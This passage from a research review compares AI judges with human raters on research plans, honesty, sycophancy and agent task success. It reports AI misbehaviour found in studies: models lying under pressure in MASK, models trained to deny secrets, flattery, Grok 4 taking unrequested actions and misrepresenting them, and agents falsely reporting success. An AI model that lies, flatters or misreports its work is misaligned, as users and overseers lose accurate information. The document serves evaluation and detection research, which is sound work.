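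The likely reason is that models rewarded proposals for answering the question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. A model can also judge proposals poorly and still be good at other parts of research. The best model tested in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) was better than the expert baseline at designing experiments.

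The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The proposals were also unusually hard for a model to tell apart. Opus 4.6 had already graded and filtered them several times, which probably removed many of the weaknesses a model can detect.

### Other comparisons with experts

Model judges did better in a larger study, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 6,000 comparisons of machine-generated ideas from 105 computer scientists. The best of 14 model judges matched the experts' overall preference 72.56% of the time, and most scored below 70%. The judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility, which the paper attributes to ideas that look plausible but have weak methods.

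The experts agreed with one another on only 56.8% of comparisons, but this does not show that the judge outperformed them. Experts could answer "tie" or "both bad" instead of picking a winner, and the judge's figure is a "soft" accuracy that probably gives partial credit for ties. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, which is high for such a low rate of agreement. Both figures would make sense if most disagreements were between a win and a tie, and experts rarely chose opposite winners.

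*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports similar agreement between model judges and two annotators: 76.7% on likely citation impact and 72.4% on originality, each based on about 60 responses. Each comparison was between a model's proposal and a real one, so if the judges and annotators both usually favoured the same side, some of their agreement may be chance.

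### Sound and unsound plans

A narrower question is whether a plan is sound, meaning that its experiments can test its hypothesis. If researchers want to show that a new training method makes a chatbot more truthful but never test a chatbot trained without it, the plan is unsound. A sound plan can still be a waste of time if its research question is trivial.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. They used the reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 plans sound and 458 unsound, leaving out papers with middling scores or much disagreement between reviewers. Twelve models then judged the plans.

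With an ordinary prompt, the judges passed 91.8% of the sound plans but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When a harsher prompt told them to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they passed only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

The harsher prompt seems to have made the judges stricter rather than better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. A higher cutoff for passing plans makes a judge reject more of both kinds, even if its scores are no more accurate. The judges passed sound plans 17.8 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the ordinary prompt, and 16.3 points more often with the harsher one.

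Some individual judges seem to contradict this. Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.3% under the harsher prompt. But balanced accuracy can rise just because the cutoff moves to a better place. Signal detection theory, which studies how people and machines tell signals from noise, has a measure that separates the two effects:

d′ = z(share of sound plans passed) − z(share of unsound plans passed)

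Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the judge's internal scores for sound and unsound plans follow normal curves with equal spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge that cannot tell sound plans from unsound ones, and changing the cutoff for a pass does not affect it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published pass rates.

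| Judge | Prompt | Sound plans passed | Unsound plans passed | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary | 99.4% | 98.0% | 50.7% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | harsher | 76.1% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | harsher | 66.4% | 27.8% | 69.3% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ordinary | 94.8% | 62.8% | 66.0% | 1.30 |
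| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | harsher | 18.8% | 5.6% | 56.6% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 69.6% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | harsher | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | none |

The harsher prompt gives Opus a better cutoff but a lower d′. It didn't raise d′ by more than about 0.05 for any of the ten models where d′ can be calculated under both prompts. It also made GPT-5.4 reject everything, so a prompt that improves one judge's cutoff can make another judge useless.

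The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, which might explain why the judges disagreed with them. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers assess 327 of the plans without seeing the results, with one researcher per plan. Under the ordinary prompt, the judges still passed 64.8% of the plans these researchers labelled unsound.

The published percentages also allow a rough comparison between the researchers and the judges. The researchers had a balanced accuracy of about 75% against the ICLR labels for those 327 plans, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 69%. The researchers were strict, passing only 58% of the plans that the reviewers considered sound. The comparison suggests that people could find flaws in the plans that the judges missed, although 75% is not a firm upper limit on human accuracy.

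Model judges catch blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound plans with ones that did not fit the hypothesis, the share that GPT-5.4 passed fell from 77% to 1%. Access to related literature helped less. A judge that searched for earlier work still passed 65.7% of unsound plans at its strictest reported setting.

### Learning from publication records

Training a model on past publication decisions may teach it to judge research ideas in ways that instructions do not. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on research pitches labelled with the standing of the journal that published the work. The pitches gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal.

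In management research, the models were trained on 4,479 pitches and tested on 120 newer ones, 30 from each of four journal tiers. The human experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches.

| Who chose the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| One expert, average | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% |
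| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Four trained models | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority figure covers only the 89 pitches on which the experts' vote was not tied. The experts' chance-corrected agreement on the exact tier was 0.05, but it was 0.31 when near misses counted as smaller disagreements. The untrained models often rated pitches too highly, and six of the 11 never chose the lowest tier.

The results differed when the models chose the better of two pitches. On 300 pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after, while the untrained GPT-5.2 scored 78.7%. The untrained models could therefore rank many pitches correctly, so much of what training added in the four-tier test was probably knowledge of where the tier boundaries lie.

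### Quality, or what journals accept?

The study labels each idea by the tier of the journal that published it, so a brilliant idea in a minor journal counts as a poor one. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the tier is a proxy for how a field values work, and that models trained on it may inherit a bias towards incremental research and dominant schools of thought. The comparison with experts also favours the trained models, which had seen thousands of labelled examples. The experts had to predict a journal's decision without the methods and results that normally influence it.

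Gong and colleagues argue that the trained models did not rely on superficial cues, because the untrained versions would then have beaten chance too. But training could have taught the models which topics and phrases go with which journals. With shortened pitches, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, which is some evidence that it did not depend entirely on the full wording. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell further, from 57.5% to 33.3%.

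Even the larger model's success on short pitches is not evidence that it can tell a good idea from a fashionable one. Every pitch in the test came from a published article, so the results do not show whether the models could reject ideas that failed or never reached a journal. Accuracy also varied by field, from 55.0% for the best model in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. This may reflect how distinctive each field's journals are.

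A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 still scored 46.7% on the new management pitches, but it assigned about 50% too many to the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to tougher competition for space in the leading journals. More submissions don't make an idea less valuable, so these models are learning at least partly what journals accept.

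## Honesty

A judge of honesty, like a judge of research plans, often lacks the information it most needs, because a statement may not show what the model believed when making it. A speaker is honest when they say what they believe, whether or not it is true. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a heater. A salesperson who missed the notice and calls the heater safe is wrong but honest. If a salesperson believes a heater is dangerous and tells a customer it is safe, they are lying, even if they have mistaken it for the recalled one and it really is safe.

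*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. Accuracy, a separate property, is how well the belief matches the facts.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so these studies use working definitions. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour.

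### What the transcript leaves out

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a heater that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire risk. The table shows five possible replies.

| Case | Reply | Honest? | What a judge needs to know | Is it in the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | "It's safe", from a chatbot with no record of the recall | yes | what the chatbot believed | rarely |
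| Lie | "It's safe", from a chatbot that knows about the recall | no | what the chatbot believed, and whether it meant the customer to believe the reply | only if its instructions or written reasoning show this |
| Misleading truth | "It passed every test before it went on sale" | no, if meant to mislead | what the chatbot knew and left out, and why | the missing fact sometimes, the reason rarely |
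| Role-play | "Safe as houses!", in a comic sketch the customer asked for | yes | whether both sides understood it as fiction | usually, if the request is there |
| Agreement to please | "You're right, the recall was just paperwork" | no, if the chatbot believes otherwise | what it would have said if the customer had not given an opinion | no |

The first two replies are identical. Looking up the recall shows that both are false, but not which chatbot knew about it.

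Lies are much easier to grade when the judge can see what the model had been told. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two annotators labelled 60 items using only the dialogue and the relevant policy facts. The judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with their final labels at a kappa of 0.815, and people rejected 9.3% of the lies it reported. The researchers also used these items to choose the judge, so its figures may be slightly better than they would be on new items.

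A model can mislead without saying anything false, so a definition of deception has to cover more than false statements. *DECOR* (2026) also counts concealment, such as leaving out a serious risk, and equivocation, such as using vague wording to hide a problem. Two experts labelled the model's written thoughts and its reply separately in 600 scenarios. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.80 in most subject areas, but only 0.554 on replies about education.

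### How MASK compares a statement with a belief

MASK tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

1. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. For example, it might have to write a press release for a politician who boasts of having almost ended poverty.
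2. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask the same model about the poverty rate three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
3. **Extract the answers.** A model judge reads each response and records which answer it gives to the proposition. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no clear answer.
4. **Compare them.** A program labels the example a lie if the press release contradicts a consistent belief. It records evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs separately.

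The judge therefore only has to decide whether a text states that the poverty rate was above 5%, not whether the model lied. This is much like matching an answer to a reference. Ren and colleagues report that asking a judge to compare the statement and the belief directly was unreliable.

They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. A yes-or-no example needs six readings, one of the pressured reply and five of the neutral answers, so small errors add up. If any mistake spoiled the label and mistakes were independent, the judge would have to get each reading right about 97.6% of the time to reach 86.4% overall. Its actual accuracy per reading may be lower, because some mistakes would not change the label.

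Models rank differently depending on whether their statements are compared with their beliefs or with the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that counted every false statement as dishonest would not have shown this difference.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can raise it by dodging questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, the lowest rate among the ten models the paper lists, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, so the chatbot that mentions only the heater's safety tests would not count as lying. It also builds the intention to mislead into its scenarios instead of checking for it.

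### Whether beliefs stay the same

MASK assumes that a model still holds its belief when the pressure begins. The repeated questions help to rule out guesses, because a model that answered yes or no at random would pass all five checks only one time in sixteen. Ren and colleagues also avoided prompts that offer new evidence, since these could change the belief.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give evidence that the assumption can still fail. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere error.

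Role-play can also make it hard to tell a lie from fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions in which it snapped to attention, and assured the President that everything was secure. This would count as a lie under MASK, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction.

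This scenario belongs to a group in which the prompt supplies the facts, so MASK includes no neutral questions for it, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. We can therefore be sure what the model was told, but not whether it took the situation seriously.

Most of the Google models that Smith and colleagues tested judged MASK's prompts much less plausible than real ones. When asked who had probably written MASK's prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. But the question may have prompted that answer, so this does not show that the model had detected anything odd while answering the original prompt.

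Still, Ren and colleagues have some evidence that MASK detects lies that models recognise as lies. When they asked GPT-4o follow-up questions designed to remove the pressure to lie, its account of whether it had lied matched MASK's label in 83.6% of cases.

### The missing ground truth

To measure how often a judge misses deception, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that there are not enough of these for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an example therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and the same behaviour can often fit several explanations.

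A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to tell is to see whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical.

Language models are harder to interpret than dogs. People have a fair idea of what a dog wants, which helps them infer what it believes, but they are often unsure about both a model's goals and its beliefs. A dog's actions can also reveal what it believes, whereas a chatbot usually produces only words, and if it contradicts itself, neither statement is obviously the one it believes.

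The argument applies to human labels too, because a person reading the transcript has to make the same inference. If a person and a model judge both call a reply deceptive, they may have responded to the same misleading cue. Their agreement shows that they apply a definition the same way, but not that the model that wrote the reply intended to deceive anyone.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet show whether deception detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors must fail. They exclude sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) from this argument because researchers can measure it from behaviour alone.

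### Planted lies and other replies

One reply is to set aside intent and look for statements the model believes are false. This is simpler, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples and first labelled them using signals such as whether an answer changed under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the examples with full information about how they were produced, and about 25% of the labels changed.

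For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because it seems to be the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Some answers had probably changed at random, and it is debatable whether the others were lies. Hopkins and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels often matched their own better than the original labels did, but they found even their best labels hard to trust.

A judge can also read the model's written reasoning, which may state a plan to deceive. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Nano the question, the reasoning, the answer and the correct or expected response. Its F1 score for detecting deceptive responses was 0.916 against human labels. But if researchers label a response deceptive only when the reasoning reveals the deception, they will label all other deceptive responses honest and cannot test whether a judge would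 catch them.

Researchers can also train the behaviour into a model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models that mention a secret in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, one group works out the user's gender and uses it, but denies knowing it. To check that the models held these beliefs and had not just learned to write them, the researchers gave the models new tasks in which the beliefs should affect their behaviour.

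A judge that read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models. Three detectors that used the model's internal activity or word probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had led models to lie. Comparing the judge with the detectors favours the judge, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs. Tests with planted lies also exclude lies that leave no trace, because researchers must be able to detect a lie somehow to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

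Agents that act as well as talk provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studied games in which one agent is an imposter. Across 48 game logs, people agreed with one another on the deceptive acts at a kappa of 0.792, and the judge agreed with people at 0.709. The researchers know which agent is the imposter, but that agent is playing an assigned part, so the problem of role-play remains.

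Tests so far provide little evidence about whether a judge that can detect simple lies can also detect harder ones. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, reports that many of the lies involved facts a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. It points out that a model can also lie about how it weighed the evidence, in which case a weaker judge may have nothing to check.

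### Grading sycophancy

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that covers five ways a reply can protect a user's self-image. The reply can comfort the user without criticism, approve of what they did, use indirect language, suggest only mild action or accept a doubtful assumption. In one example, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users said yes, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

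Three later papers also compare model judges with people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reuses the ELEPHANT judge for moral approval. *PersistBench* (2026) studies models that remember earlier conversations, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when users disagree with them.

| Study | What the judge decided | Responses people labelled | Judge and people | Between people |
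|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | whether each of five behaviours was present | 750 (150 per behaviour) | accuracy above 83%, kappa at least 0.65 | kappa at least 0.63 |
| *Interaction Context* | whether the reply says the user did wrong | 300 | 81.5%, kappa 0.63 | 75.2% |
| *PersistBench* | whether the reply was unacceptably sycophantic | 50 | 78%, kappa 0.54 | – |
| *Epistemic Authority* | what happened to the model's original claim (four options) | 320 (100 by two people) | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |

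The first two rows favour the judge because they compare it with the majority of three people. The annotators were the authors or people familiar with the project, so outsiders might agree less.

When both people chose the same label, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, matched them only 44.9% of the time. It therefore made mistakes of its own, although the last row seems to show that the judge and the people found the task equally hard. This match rate rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four options to whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

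The ELEPHANT judge decides whether a behaviour is present, not whether there is too much of it. The evidence of excess comes from comparing models with people. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies to open-ended questions, and people in 22%. For moral approval, the standard is a Reddit community's verdict. A model that sincerely approved of something the community condemned would count as sycophantic, even though it was being honest.

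*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a better test of whether a model is just siding with the user. It takes 1,000 conflicts from ELEPHANT and presents each from both people's points of view. If the model tells each person that they are in the right, it has probably adapted its verdict to the listener, although in some conflicts both people may be blameless. The researchers read the result from the pair of answers, so no model judge has to assess sycophancy. Like MASK, this replaces a hard judgment about one reply with an easier comparison between two.

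Flattery can't be checked by such a simple comparison. In the tests of attachment to chatbots described earlier, even Claude Opus 4.6 was well below the human level at recognising it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, the judge's ratings of flattery and agreement correlated with people's at least as well as people's ratings correlated with one another, on 320 judge–human and 160 human–human comparisons of conversations. The paper's headline figures, 79.0% agreement between the judge and people and 72.9% between people, measure agreement on which considerations came up in each conversation, not on flattery.

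### Judges in automated audits

Petri, an automated audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to test another and judges to score the conversation for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. The auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools. In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models and passed the most worrying conversations to people for review.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with two auditors, making 362 conversations for each model, and had three judges from different companies score every conversation. The announcement does not report how well these judges agree with people. According to the announcement, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios are included.

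One result was that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. A judge can support this finding by comparing Grok's answers with the record of its actions, much as it could catch an agent that wrongly reports success. The judge can tell from the record that Grok's answers were false, but not why Grok gave them.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of 11 judges with human scores on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With so few conversations, the figure for Opus is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, with three or four conversations each, so the result is weak evidence about how well judges assess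 deception or sycophancy. The researchers had refined the prompts by studying these two judges' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on planted behaviours. They gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. Whether a model had been given that instruction therefore did not reliably show how it behaved, and people had to read the conversations to find out why.

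This test shows that Bloom can detect a difference between two groups of conversations, not that each verdict is right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides similar evidence. Three model judges reproduced the patterns that human raters found, including differences between a chatbot designed to be more sycophantic and one designed to be less so.

More recent audits still use small human samples. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges on 10 conversations each, and one of them agreed with the annotator on only 7. On a sample that small, 70% agreement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the paper says that the check can detect only serious problems. It attributes the disagreement to the annotator misreading the rubric. That may be right, but researchers who explain disagreements this way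 after seeing them need fresh labels to confirm that the judge is reliable.

In 2026, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

### Do human readers have an advantage?

People who read only the transcript have no special access to what a model believed. In the studies above, model judges often agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other, although they still make more mistakes than people do on the game logs and the four-way labels.

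The person in the conversation may be a particularly poor judge of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users tried assistants with different instructions, including one told to put accuracy above agreement. In a separate benchmark that put the assistants under conversational pressure, that assistant was accurate on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Users nevertheless found the more accurate assistant less satisfying and less trustworthy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people were 13% more likely to say they would use a model again after it had been sycophantic.

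Confident wording can also sway readers without flattery. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers and asked which they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of pairs, they chose the one the model had said it could defend more firmly.

Adding a person to a good deception detector can make the results worse. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured how well people detected deception with advice from a model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the model alone scored 0.90, while people who had its advice scored 0.76.

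People and model judges may also understand a criterion differently. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated 73 responses and treated refusing a request as almost the same as not flattering the user, while four model judges distinguished between the two. The paper leaves open which reading is better, and its raters were not independent of the project. But the judges' distinction is at least sensible, because a polite refusal can still flatter the user.

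People have an advantage when they can investigate further. Someone who suspects the shop's chatbot of lying can open a new conversation, ask neutrally whether the heater has been recalled, and read the chatbot's instructions. A model judge given the same evidence can use it too, and MASK automates part of the process. Neither a person nor a model judge can tell what the chatbot believes from "It's safe" alone.

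## Success on long tasks

When an AI agent books a trip or edits a spreadsheet, a judge has to use its trajectory, the full record of what it did and saw, to decide whether the agent succeeded. A trajectory can include hundreds of screenshots, far more evidence than a single chatbot reply provides and often too much to read carefully.

Success depends on several things, which the following cases from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, illustrate:

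- Reaching the goal. An agent found the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps that a user had asked about, but never gave the user the list.
- Following the constraints. A user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and then picked a car that was not the cheapest.
- Avoiding side effects. A user asked an agent only to compare delivery options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.
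- Acting well when something blocks the way. If a website demands a login that the agent doesn't have, the agent can't reach the goal, but it can report the problem instead of inventing an answer.

A run can fail on one of these points and still look finished. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording of someone making a logo in two graphics programs. The instruction asked for a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. The colouring and export go as requested, so a judge will miss the mistake unless it compares the shape with the instruction.

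### Mistakes that surface late

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long an agent's mistakes stay hidden in *CUA-Recovery*. In 619 failed runs by six agents, they marked the step that caused the failure and the first step at which the failure became evident. The median gap was 17 steps. Among the runs where the mistake became evident at all, 60% showed it only at the last step.

In one run, a user asked the agent, Kimi K3, for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway. The failure became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The delay between an error and its first visible sign may be shorter in ordinary work, because Hu and colleagues built their tasks so that later steps depended on earlier ones.

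A judge therefore needs to see more than the end of a run. In one test by Lù and colleagues, a judge given the instruction and the final screenshot reached a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

Early judges of web agents passed many failed runs. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,302 runs labelled by experts. No judge tested on it had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time.

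Low precision partly reflects how often the agents failed. Only 27% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that passed 80% of the successful runs and 13% of the failed ones would have a precision of about 70%.

The expert labels may also be too generous. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the benchmark's experts had called successful and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the stricter reading is right, the judges' precision was even lower than it seemed.

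### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, built a judge called the Universal Verifier. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and a program keeps the most relevant few for each one.
3. A model scores the rubric from the agent's written record of its actions, then scores it again with the selected screenshots. A difference between the scores may reveal a claim that the agent made up.
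4. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that nobody requested, because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong.
5. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
6. A model classifies each mistake and identifies the step where it happened.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 calls to a model.

In early versions, a single call both wrote the rubric and applied it, and the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Rubrics also included requirements the user had never stated. For a task to find a concert in Nashville and then find songs by the performers, the old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With a rubric limited to the request, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in kappa to better rubrics.

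The verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available

Only criteria that apply count towards the total. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight. It earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, which gives 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9.

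The outcome score is a yes or no for whether the user got what they wanted. It differs from the process score mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. An agent that meets a login wall and clearly reports it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. If it finds the correct answer through another source, it succeeds on both. If it gives up after one failed attempt, it loses process points because it could have tried harder.

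### Does it agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier, which uses GPT-5.2, with two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots together, while WebJudge first selects the most relevant ones. The researchers tested each earlier judge with its original model and with GPT-5.2. The table shows the outcome results on 140 runs that the researchers' own experts labelled.

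| Judge | Model | Kappa | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

The newer model made both earlier judges stricter. WebJudge's d′, which measures accuracy separately from strictness, rose only from about 1.2 to 1.3. The Universal Verifier's d′ was roughly 2.8, so its procedure seems to matter more than its model. But the researchers had used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, so it may do worse on new runs.

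In the second test, outside annotators labelled 106 new runs. The verifier's kappa with their labels was 0.58, compared with 0.13 to 0.36 for the earlier judges. It passed 8% of the failed runs, while the earlier judges passed 26% to 60%. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

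However, the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict and reasons before they settled on these labels. The verifier's kappa for outcome was only 0.39 against the labels they had first given without seeing the verdict, compared with 0.57 between people. It rejected 62% of the runs that people had passed. The claim of human-level agreement is better supported for process, where the verifier's kappa against those first labels was 0.43 and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.36 to 0.45.

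Annotators changed about 17% of the outcome labels after seeing the verifier's verdict, nearly all from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected mistakes. One annotator had passed the Porsche run because the filters were right, and noticed the cheaper car only after reading the verifier's explanation. But annotators may also have accepted some verdicts because its explanations were persuasive. To find out how many, other experts would have to review the disputed runs without knowing which verdict came from the verifier.

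The low false-pass rate is better supported, since it was 5% even against the blind labels. But the verifier also rejects many successes, which lowers agents' benchmark scores. WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6% of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. If the verifier's measured error rates apply to these runs too, the agent succeeded in roughly half of them.

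The researchers also had the AI agent Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, write the verifier's prompts from scratch. Its prompts levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55, while the human expert's reached about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors, whereas the expert drew general rules from them, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's prompts, it found further improvements. But identical prompts gave kappas between 0.64 and 0.71 on different runs, so small gains may be noise.

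Hu and colleagues tested another strict judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, which checks one rubric item at a time. A task counted as passed if any of three attempts met every item. On 80 tasks, the judge passed 15 of the 20 that people passed and none of the 60 that people failed, which gives a kappa of 0.818. Because the sample had only 60 failures, the judge's actual false-pass rate could still be as high as 6%.

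This judge reads terminal output as well as screenshots, because some agents work mostly through typed commands and produce few screenshots. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's score on the MyPCBench benchmark rose from the official 45.1% to 85.0% once the judge could read both. But the 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the official figure uses a different measure, so the extra evidence probably explains only part of the rise.

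### Recordings with swapped instructions

AgentHorizon tests whether judges notice small departures from an instruction. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Each recording is a candidate success when judged against the instruction the annotator was following, and a candidate failure when judged against the other instruction in the pair. In one candidate failure, for example, the person drew a pentagon because they were following the other instruction.

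A judge can't do well on this test by recognising competent work, because the same recording can be a success under one instruction and a failure under another. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful.

The annotators made 850 recordings. Reviewers confirmed all 850 candidate failures but only 523 of the candidate successes, and dropped the other 327 because they could not resolve concerns about them. So even when a professional carried out an instruction that they or a colleague had written, reviewers could not confirm success in 38% of cases. The remaining successes are probably clearer than those a judge would meet in practice. The researchers did not measure how often independent reviewers agree, so there is no human agreement rate to compare a model judge against.

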